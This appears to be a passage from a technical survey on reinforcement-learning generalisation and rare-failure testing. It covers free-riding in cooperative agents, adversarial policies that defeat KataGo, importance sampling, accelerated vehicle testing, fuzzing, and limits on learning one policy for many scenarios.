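In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' poor performance with unfamiliar partners partly to *free-riding*. Two agents that train together can settle into an arrangement where one does most of the work. Their joint score may be high, but the agent that does less performs badly if a new partner contributes less than the old one. Agents can also become too dependent on the habits of their training partners, much as driving policies can overfit to the other drivers in their training simulations.

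The proposed remedy is to train each agent as though an imaginary adversary could change its partner's behaviour, at a price. Write $q$ for the partner's usual behaviour, $p$ for the altered behaviour, and $U(x,p)$ for the expected reward of an agent with policy $x$. The agent maximises

$$U_\tau(x,q) = \min_{p}\left[\,U(x,p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\right]$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $p$ is from $q$, and $\tau$ sets the degree of risk aversion. As $\tau$ approaches zero, any change becomes too expensive for the adversary and the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\tau$ grows, the formula approaches the worst case. In between, the price discourages the adversary from simply blocking the serving counter, which is what made worst-case search useless in Overcooked.

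In an invented example, a partner works in 95% of episodes and idles in the other 5%. A free-riding agent earns 1 when the partner works and 0 when it idles. An agent that does its share earns 0.9 when the partner works and 0.6 when it idles, because effort reduces its reward. The free-rider has the higher average, 0.95 against 0.885. The risk-averse value is the minimum, which equals $-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln \mathbb{E}_q[e^{-\tau u}]$, where $u$ is the reward in an episode. At $\tau = 5$ this is 0.58 for the free-rider and 0.87 for the agent that does its share, so the order reverses.

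Qu and colleagues prove a similar general result for symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. If both players' $\tau$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, their effort costs differ by at most $\delta$ in every equilibrium. The constant $C$ depends on the game and on how random the players' choices are.

Up to a point, caution may not lower average performance. In another of their examples, two robots push an object toward a target. Both lose reward if the object misses the target, and each also loses reward for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each robot applies a third of the required force, and the object falls short. Some risk aversion makes both push harder, and both end up better off. They do best when each supplies 40% of the required force. If each supplies half, the object reaches the target, but the extra effort leaves both robots worse off than at a third.

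The experiments compared the new algorithm, SRPO, with IPPO, a common method in which each agent learns independently. Across several cooperative benchmarks, SRPO coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners, while IPPO tended to produce free-riding. Risk aversion lowered performance in some of the games, so it does not always help as it did in the robot example.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

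In a competitive game, the opponent is supposed to try to win, so the adversary needs no restrictions. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move.

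For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but during its own search it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Training began against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

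The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It led KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer-Go scoring rules being used, then passed too, which ended the game. This is close to a technicality, and the researchers blocked it with a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

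Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different kind of adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
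| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo and the other two for the original. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo but does not remove the weakness. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which is more than the first adversary took.

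The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. No single rating of playing strength can represent this cycle. A high rating earned against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how an agent will perform against the opponent that is hardest for it.

KataGo came out in 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness before. Its failure rate against ordinary opponents must have been very low. Then Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people later used the same attack on several other strong programs.

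So the probability of a failure can depend on opponents as well as the environment. Nobody wets the floor to make the maze robot crash, but when opponents choose the scenario, a failure can go from almost unknown to routine once the method is public. The adversary was much less effective against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players who understood the idea could beat both.

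### Attempts to close the gap in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against networks that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 visits.

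In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first of these alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups.

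| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
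| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which is new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from capturing back. All the other attacks in the table are versions of the ring. They differ in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, differences a human player hardly needs to think about. After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had trained on, but it had not learned to handle rings in general. Moving to a transformer did not solve the problem either, so the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never have to judge such positions correctly.

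The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of its victim's training computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won almost no games at 4,096. Learning to resist known attacks also took relatively little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that the main need is a faster way to produce varied ones.

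All these attacks also required the victim to stay the same while the adversary trained against it. This is realistic for a program that anyone can download. A program that kept learning from its opponents during use would be harder to attack this way. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence but did not test it.

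## How can the rate of rare failures be estimated?

A search for failures runs the agent in harder scenarios than usual, so the share of runs that fail overstates the failure rate under the ordinary distribution. For example, KataGo lost 72% of its games to the ring adversary at 10 million visits per move, but it does not lose 72% of its games in general. A tester can correct for this with *importance sampling* if they know how much more often the search produces each scenario than random sampling would.

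### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Suppose the maze robot fails only in a certain 1% of mazes, and in those it fails one time in ten. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A test of 1,000 random mazes will include about ten from that 1% and produce one failure on average, though quite possibly none.

Suppose the tester instead draws 500 mazes from the dangerous 1% and 500 from the rest. The robot will fail about 50 times. Dangerous mazes now make up 50% of the test instead of 1%, so each failure in a dangerous maze should count as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

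In general, if scenario $\theta$ has probability $p(\theta)$ in the benchmark and the tester draws it with probability $q(\theta)$, the estimated failure rate after $n$ episodes is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(\theta_t)}{q(\theta_t)}\,C_t$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. A good $q$ makes it more precise. In the example, the standard error falls from about 0.001, as large as the failure rate itself, to 0.00014. Ordinary testing would need about 53,000 episodes to do as well.

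The tester could draw all 1,000 mazes from the dangerous 1% and get an even smaller standard error, but the test would then miss any failures in the other 99%. Suppose the robot also fails once in 1,000 attempts in those other mazes, which nobody suspects. The true failure rate is then about 0.002, but the estimate stays near 0.001 however long the test runs. If the tester runs 500 of the 1,000 episodes in the other mazes, the method is unbiased again, but there is a 61% chance that none of those 500 ends in failure, so most tests still give an estimate of about half the true rate. A single failure among the 500 has a weight of 1.98 and roughly triples the estimate.

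### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

In practice, the tester does not have a list of dangerous mazes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict dangerous cases. They tested agents on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, the agent controls a humanoid that starts in a random standing pose, and fails if the humanoid falls.

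After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. To train a predictor on the finished agent's failures, the researchers would have needed far more episodes than they had used to train the agent. Instead, they used data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. During training, they had recorded each starting scenario, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest data, from when the agent failed very often, and trained the predictor, a neural network, on the rest. The predictor $f(\theta)$ estimates the probability that the agent will fail in scenario $\theta$.

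To search for a failure, the tester draws a large batch of ordinary scenarios (10,000 for the humanoid and 1,000 for driving) and runs the agent only in the one where the network predicts the highest probability of failure. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch. This is efficient because the network can score a scenario much faster than a simulator can run an episode.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester proceeds as follows:

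1. Draw a scenario from the ordinary distribution.
2. Accept it with probability $\sqrt{f(\theta)}$, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent in the accepted scenario. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{f(\theta)}$ to a running total.
4. After $n$ runs, divide the total by $n$ and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large sample of ordinary scenarios.

This is the same calculation as in the maze example, but the weights vary from scenario to scenario. Uesato and colleagues prove that accepting scenarios in proportion to the square root of $f$ gives the most precise estimate if $f$ is correct. The square root appears because the agent can fail on one run of a scenario and succeed on another. If the agent fails 64% of the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another equally common one, the tester should run the first scenario 8 times as often as the second, not 64 times as often.

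The predictor does not have to get the overall level of risk right. If it doubles every failure probability, the most dangerous scenarios still rank first, and the average in step 4 cancels the error in the weights. This helps because early versions of an agent provide much more information about where it fails than about how often the finished agent will fail.

| Episodes needed | Humanoid | Driving |
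|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| For a reliable estimate, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| For a reliable estimate, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. An estimate is "reliable" if it has a 95% chance of falling between a third of the true rate and three times the true rate. For the humanoid, the median search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The saving in estimation is smaller, at 34-fold for the humanoid compared with roughly 3,000-fold in search. A search ends at the first failure of any kind, but a good estimate requires sampling all the kinds of failure that contribute to the rate.

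Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so the researchers could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they found a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not necessarily the safest, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training, whereas average return usually rises fairly steadily. This is probably because the agent failed so rarely during training that it had few failures to learn from.

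### When strong and weak agents fail differently

This method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. Suppose early versions of the maze robot mostly got stuck in dead ends, while the finished robot handles those and fails only on wet floors. A predictor trained on the early versions will give high scores to dead ends and low scores to wet floors, so the search will keep sending the robot into dead ends, where it succeeds. Because the search rarely tests wet floors, the estimate will usually be too low, but it will occasionally jump when a wet-floor failure turns up with a very large weight.

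A hint of this problem appeared in the humanoid experiments. As a simpler alternative, Uesato and colleagues reran each finished agent in the scenarios where it had failed during training. This found a failure after a median of about 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed. But after training, one of the five agents succeeded in all the scenarios it had previously failed, although it still failed in others.

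The predictor did better because it could generalise to scenarios that the agent had not encountered in training. Uesato and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to miss many failures, because its training data came from weaker agents and it therefore tends to overestimate risk. The humanoid version also gave higher failure probabilities to scenarios unlike those in its training data. The accuracy of the estimates is further evidence that the predictor covered the important failures, but checking it required knowing the true failure rate. For the humanoid, the researchers measured that rate by running 20 million random episodes, which would not be possible with a physical robot.

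They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses their estimate, and otherwise uses the guided estimate. This at most doubles the amount of testing needed for random testing alone. It protects less against a bad predictor when failures are very rare, because the random tests will then find nothing and the tester will fall back on the guided estimate. Reporting the rule-of-three limit from the random tests as well would be sensible, since it does not depend on the predictor.

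Near misses also provide information about rare failures. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a continuous measure of safety, mainly the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive. The aim is to estimate the probability that this time falls below a safety threshold in normal traffic. A drive with a minimum of half a second gives the tester a better idea of where to look for failures than one with a minimum of ten seconds, even if neither ends in a crash. This method requires a measure that gets worse as a failure gets closer, which is easier to find for collisions than for errors such as a robot misreading a sign.

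### Accelerated tests for automated vehicles

Dangerous driving events are so rare, among so many possible situations, that most data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. It gets worse as vehicles improve, because a safer vehicle produces fewer dangerous events to learn from or count.

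Importance sampling is also harder in traffic than in a maze, because a drive involves hundreds of decisions by other drivers. If the tester changes the probability of each decision, the weight of the drive is the product of the weights of its decisions. Suppose there are 100 decisions, each with a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, equally often. The average weight of a drive is 1, but a drive with 50 of each has a weight below one millionth. A few drives with enormous weights therefore determine the estimate, and a test of practical length may include none of them.

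Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by changing only a few of the simulated vehicles' decisions. They used recordings of highway driving in Michigan to estimate how often human drivers accelerate, brake or change lanes in a given situation, and simulated traffic with the same frequencies. At each step, their program multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated probability that the tested vehicle would crash as a result. The product is the manoeuvre's *criticality*. The program may then change the behaviour of the nearby vehicle whose possible manoeuvres have the highest total criticality, while the others drive normally.

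In an invented example, this vehicle has two dangerous options. It cuts in with a natural probability of 0.001, which would cause a crash 20% of the time, or brakes hard with a probability of 0.01, which would cause a crash 0.1% of the time. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives criticalities of 0.0002 and 0.00001, so cutting in accounts for 95% of the total. The program samples from the natural probabilities half the time and in proportion to criticality the other half. The vehicle now cuts in about 48% of the time instead of 0.1%, and a crash that follows gets a weight of about 0.002. Keeping half the samples natural keeps the weight of any single decision at or below 2, which limits the effect of errors in the criticality estimates.

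In the experiments, the program changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested vehicle. Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles, one built from standard models of human driving and the other trained by reinforcement learning. For the first vehicle, reaching the same precision took 87,400 test drives of 400 metres instead of 43.9 million, which made testing about 500 times faster. For the second, it took 23,200 drives instead of 141 million, which made testing about 6,000 times faster.

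The crash probabilities came from a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the tested vehicle, because a tester usually doesn't know how a company's vehicle makes decisions. The speed-up was larger for the second vehicle, even though the surrogate was more like the first, which used the same standard driving models. A poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the test less efficient, and a short test can then easily give an estimate that is too low, as in the maze example.

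In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a neural network learned which manoeuvres to change. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the simpler task of making the tested vehicle crash as often as possible, because so few moments in a drive affect whether it crashes. The researchers therefore deleted the uncritical moments from the training data (99.3% of time steps in the simpler task) and joined up the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, the resulting test needed an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. About 0.32% of drives in the altered traffic ended in a crash, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic, so crashes in the test had an average weight of about 1/20,000.

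A variant of the training method underestimated the crash rate. The team could see this because they had also simulated 234 million drives in natural traffic. They then tested a real car on two closed tracks, with simulated traffic around it. They report that their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across the experiments.

These comparisons show that accelerated testing can recover a simulator's crash rate, but not that this rate matches the one on real roads. Liu and Feng warn that errors in simulating other road users can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is. Importance sampling cannot correct these errors, because it estimates the crash rate under the simulator's own model of natural traffic.

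### Certificates and fuzzing

Some newer tests produce useful evidence about failures without estimating how often they occur. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, look at every step of an agent's run, not only its outcome. Their tasks come in ordered families. For example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point shifts by a fixed distance from one task to the next. A planner supplies example runs for the first few tasks, and the researchers train a neural network, the *certificate*, to give each state a number that meets four conditions:

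- It is zero or higher in safe states.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the goal.
- It is lower at the start of each task than at the end of the previous one.
- It is negative in unsafe states.

If the certificate's value starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step without becoming negative, the run must reach the goal within 20 steps and cannot pass through an unsafe state. Subramanian and colleagues prove that if a certificate meets all four conditions, the example runs succeed at their tasks. The proof does not cover the agent's own runs on new tasks, so for those they measure the percentage of states that violate a condition. On simulated cars and robot arms, agents with fewer violations generally solved more unseen tasks.

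The violations can help a developer locate the point where a run starts to go wrong. But in tasks with obstacles, the method counts every step after a collision as a violation, which creates some of the correlation with failure. The percentage is not a failure probability, because an agent might break a condition at many steps and still reach the goal, or break none until it crashes at the end. The method also needs good example runs, which may be hard to get for complicated tasks.

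*Fuzzing* is a software-testing technique that runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers for reinforcement learning typically work much like the search for mazes that defeat an agent. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill; in BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground; and in CARLA, a car drives through city traffic. The researchers gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated each experiment five times.

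They counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded in the same scenario, which excludes impossible scenarios. The table shows the average number of distinct failures, all of which the paper calls crashes, even running out of time.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
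| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first on all three tasks, although its CARLA results varied widely between repetitions. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, largely because it spends no time choosing tests and so runs more episodes. It fell to fourth on CARLA, where the scenarios have far more variables. Kang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies of fuzzers left out random testing.

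Random testing may have done well partly because the failures were not very rare. In a preliminary test of 1,000 random scenarios per task, the agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of scenarios. At those rates, a random tester finds a failure at least every hundred episodes or so on average. Failures of the humanoid agent that fell once in 110,000 episodes would be much harder to find, and the benchmark gives little indication of which fuzzer, if any, would find them.

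The counts also do not measure the failure rate. About 15% of MDPFuzz's CARLA scenarios ended in failure, roughly twice the rate in the preliminary test. To convert one figure to the other, a tester would need to know how likely the fuzzer was to generate each scenario. That likelihood is hard to calculate when each scenario depends on a long chain of earlier changes and results.

A testing method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures fell into two groups by the car's behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. The starting scenarios that led to failures also hardly overlapped between methods, so any one method probably misses many failures. However, the last moments before a failure look much alike across methods. For the walking robot, a classifier trained on the final 25 steps before falls found by one fuzzer usually recognised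 those found by other fuzzers with over 95% accuracy. Such a classifier could help a monitor warn of an imminent fall, but it does not identify which starting scenarios are dangerous.

Kang and colleagues also retrained the walking robot on the failures that each fuzzer had found. After they retrained it on the failures from QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures in a new 12-hour search, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz found 31% more. A developer who had used only QDFuzz would have concluded that the robot was much safer.

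### Scenarios outside the test

All these methods search only the scenarios that the tester defines. Uesato and colleagues varied the shape of the track but put no other cars on it. In MountainCar, the fuzzers could change only the car's starting position. The highway data that Feng and colleagues used in 2021 came from dry roads in daylight, at speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second. Their method can estimate a crash rate thousands of times faster than ordinary testing, but only for those conditions.

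If a simulator includes the dangerous scenarios but gives them the wrong probabilities, importance sampling can correct the estimated failure rate. For the robot that fails on wet floors, a tester could run half the episodes on wet floors, measure the failure rates on wet and dry floors separately, and then weight them by how often the floors are wet in a given building. But if the simulator has no wet floors, the tester won't observe any of these failures, and reweighting can't account for them.

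## What stands in the way of one policy that solves every scenario?

There may be no single policy that can solve every scenario in a benchmark. Even if one exists, training may fail to find it. A developer whose agent is stuck at an 80% success rate needs to know which is the problem, because a better training method can reach 100% only if such a policy exists.

### Can the agent tell which scenario it is in?

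Suppose the maze robot can always see a number that identifies the maze. We can then build a single policy out of the best policy for each maze:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \theta) = \pi^*_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state, $a$ is its action, and $\theta$ is the maze. The combined policy takes the maze's number as input and acts as the best policy for that maze would, so its regret is zero in every maze. This works however different the mazes are, as long as the robot can tell them apart. A picture of the maze can usually replace the number.

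The network also has to be large enough to represent all this behaviour. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained networks of four sizes on the Procgen games, which they introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The smallest, a design that researchers often use for Atari, almost completely failed to train. Larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels. The small network may still have been able to represent a good policy, since larger networks may also be easier to train.

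For Procgen, a policy that solves nearly every level of a given game probably exists. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, and they designed the standard games to need little or no memory. Several games also have harder variants in which the agent sees only a small patch around itself. An agent can solve those levels reliably only if it remembers what it has already seen.

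### Two doors and one try

Now suppose the robot faces two closed doors and may open only one. The goal is behind the left door in one scenario and behind the right door in the other, but the two scenarios look exactly the same.

If the robot opens the left door with probability $q$, its success rate is $q$ in one scenario and $1-q$ in the other. The lower of these can't exceed 50%, so no policy can guarantee a success rate above 50% in both scenarios. More training, a larger network or a better algorithm can't raise this limit.

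The limit changes if the robot can try again or find out more:

| What the robot can do | Highest success rate it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Open one door | 50% |
| Open a door twice, without remembering its first choice | 75% |
| Open a door twice, remembering its first choice | 100% |
| Read a sign that names the right door, then open one door | 100% |

Without memory, the robot's best approach is to pick a door at random on each try, and it fails only if it picks the wrong door twice. If it remembers that its first choice was wrong, it can open the other door. But memory doesn't help if the wrong door leads to a fall that ends the episode, because the robot gets no second try.

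Even the robot with memory can't match a specialist in both scenarios. If it tries the left door first and the goal is behind the right one, it arrives a step later than a robot built for that scenario, so its return is 1% lower with $\gamma = 0.99$. It solves both scenarios but has nonzero regret in at least one.

The probability of each scenario also matters. If the goal is behind the left door 90% of the time and the robot has one try, always opening the left door gives the highest average success rate, 90%, but fails whenever the goal is behind the other door. Tossing a coin gives a 50% chance of success in both scenarios, but lowers the average to 50%. Perfect training on the average reward would therefore produce a policy here that always fails one scenario.

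### New mazes can become two-door problems

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that something similar happens when an agent trains on a limited number of scenarios, even if it can see everything in each one. The paper calls this effect *implicit partial observability*.

Suppose the robot trains in 200 mazes, and the exit in every one is a green door on the left. "Go to the green door" and "go to the left door" both work perfectly in training. A new maze has a green door on the right and a brown door on the left. The robot sees both doors clearly, but nothing in its training determines which one is the exit. This is the two-door problem again, although a robot trained on more varied mazes would choose the right door from the same picture.

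More formally, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability, given those data, that $M$ is the true environment. To do well in new scenarios, the agent should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in $M$. The agent does not observe $M$, so this is a partially observed problem even if each possible $M$ is fully observed. The paper calls it an *epistemic POMDP*, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions with hidden information.

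This kind of uncertainty matters less in supervised learning, where a program makes one prediction per example. If an image is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a coat, the best single guess is "shirt", and it would still be "shirt" at 99%. The paper uses an image task in which the agent can guess again after a mistake, and there the best behaviour does depend on how uncertain the agent is. Say each wrong guess costs one point:

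| Policy for the uncertain image | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Guess "shirt" every time | No limit, because it never gets a coat right |
| Guess at random, "shirt" 55% of the time | 0.98 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.4 |

The 55% is the best choice for a policy that guesses at random without memory. On training images, the agent can learn every label and never make a mistake, so training doesn't teach it what to do after a wrong guess. Similarly, a robot in a new building could consult a floor plan on the wall, but reading the plan wastes time in every building it already knows, so ordinary training will discourage it from doing so.

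A recent experiment on Procgen fits this account. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of each of eight games, then tested the same networks both by drawing actions at random from the network's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. In Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders, drawing actions at random from these probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels. Always taking the most probable action scored only 0.60, less than the 1.17 scored by a completely random player.

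Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may keep repeating a failing route, whereas random movement would eventually get it out. The experiment did not isolate this mechanism. Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects, so a network can split its preference for one move among them. Merging those actions did not bring the score in Miner up to the random player's, which weakens that explanation.

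The result doesn't hold in every game. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored 25.79, while sampling actions scored 22.89. Randomness can help an agent without memory when it is stuck, but not nearly as well as remembering what failed. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* proposes training a group of policies together as an approximate solution to the epistemic POMDP, and reports better results than existing methods on unseen Procgen levels.

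### Similar scenarios can still be hard to learn together

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies how many queries an algorithm needs to find a shared policy, if one exists, for a family of environments with the same states and actions. Each query gives the algorithm the reward and the next state for one action in one state. Episodes last $H$ steps, and the total reward is at most 1.

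If the environments are close enough, the problem is trivial. Let $\xi_r$ be the largest difference in reward between two environments for the same action in the same state, and let $\xi_{tr}$ be the largest difference in their transition probabilities. Any policy's expected returns in the two environments then differ by at most

$$H\,(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

With 100 steps, identical transitions and reward differences of at most 0.0001, this limit is 0.01, so a good policy for one environment is good for all of them. With reward differences of up to 0.01, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because returns only range from 0 to 1.

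Malik and colleagues then constructed a family that seems to have every advantage except such tiny differences:

- The rewards differ by only about $1/H$, and the transitions are identical and involve no chance.
- An algorithm can quickly solve any one environment by itself.
- One policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment.

Finding a good shared policy can still provably take a number of queries that grows like the smaller of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ and $2^d$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the number of steps, and $d$ is how many numbers describe a state and action. A policy is good here if its average return comes within 0.25 of the best that a simple linear policy can achieve. With two actions, 30 steps and a large enough $d$, finding one can take on the order of a billion queries, and each extra step doubles that number.

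In a simplified example, the robot can start by going east or west. One eastern route reaches the goal in every maze, while the western route that works differs from maze to maze. Solving the mazes separately shows that both directions work, which gives no basis for choosing east. If there are many such choices, an algorithm may have to compare complete routes across mazes, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length.

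The problem becomes manageable if the shared policy is close to optimal from every state, including states it would never visit. This condition rules out the trap on the west side, because one policy would have to work there in every maze too. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the shared policy one step at a time. At each step it samples many environments, tries every action in each, estimates the return still achievable from the next state, and keeps the action with the highest average across the environments. Averaging is safe because the shared policy can continue nearly optimally from the next state in every environment.

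For each step, the algorithm samples

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

environments, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss in average return and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. For 30 steps, four actions, a loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 760,000 environments per step. That is a lot, but there are about $10^{18}$ possible routes.

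Malik and colleagues describe this positive result as preliminary, since it requires environments without randomness that share the same transitions. Their negative result concerns a worst case they designed to be difficult. It shows that a designer can't count on finding a shared policy quickly just because the scenarios are similar and easy to solve one by one, but it doesn't show that mazes or Procgen levels are this hard. The negative result also applies to learning a *representation*, a description of states that treats similar situations alike. Such a description might make the rest of the problem easy, but in the worst case finding it takes just as long.

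### Rare scenarios and conflicting updates

In practice, most agents learn by *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that increases the average return fastest. That direction is itself an average over scenarios:

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\nabla V(\pi,\theta)$$

A scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore gets a weight of 0.001 in the average reward. If each update uses 256 episodes, 77% of updates will not include that scenario at all. Solving it would barely raise the average, so a developer would not notice from the training curve whether the agent had learned it. Failing early in a scenario also leaves the agent with less data from it. If the robot crashes after 10 steps in one maze and drives for 200 steps in another, the first maze supplies a twentieth as many steps to learn from. Training more often on hard scenarios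 is an obvious remedy, but it has its own problems, which the next section covers.

Updates for different scenarios can also work against each other, because they change the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients for two equally common tasks are

$$g_1 = (4,\,1), \qquad g_2 = (-1,\,1)$$

Increasing the first weight improves task 1 but makes task 2 worse. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients is $4 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -3$. Because it is negative, a small step along either gradient makes the other task worse.

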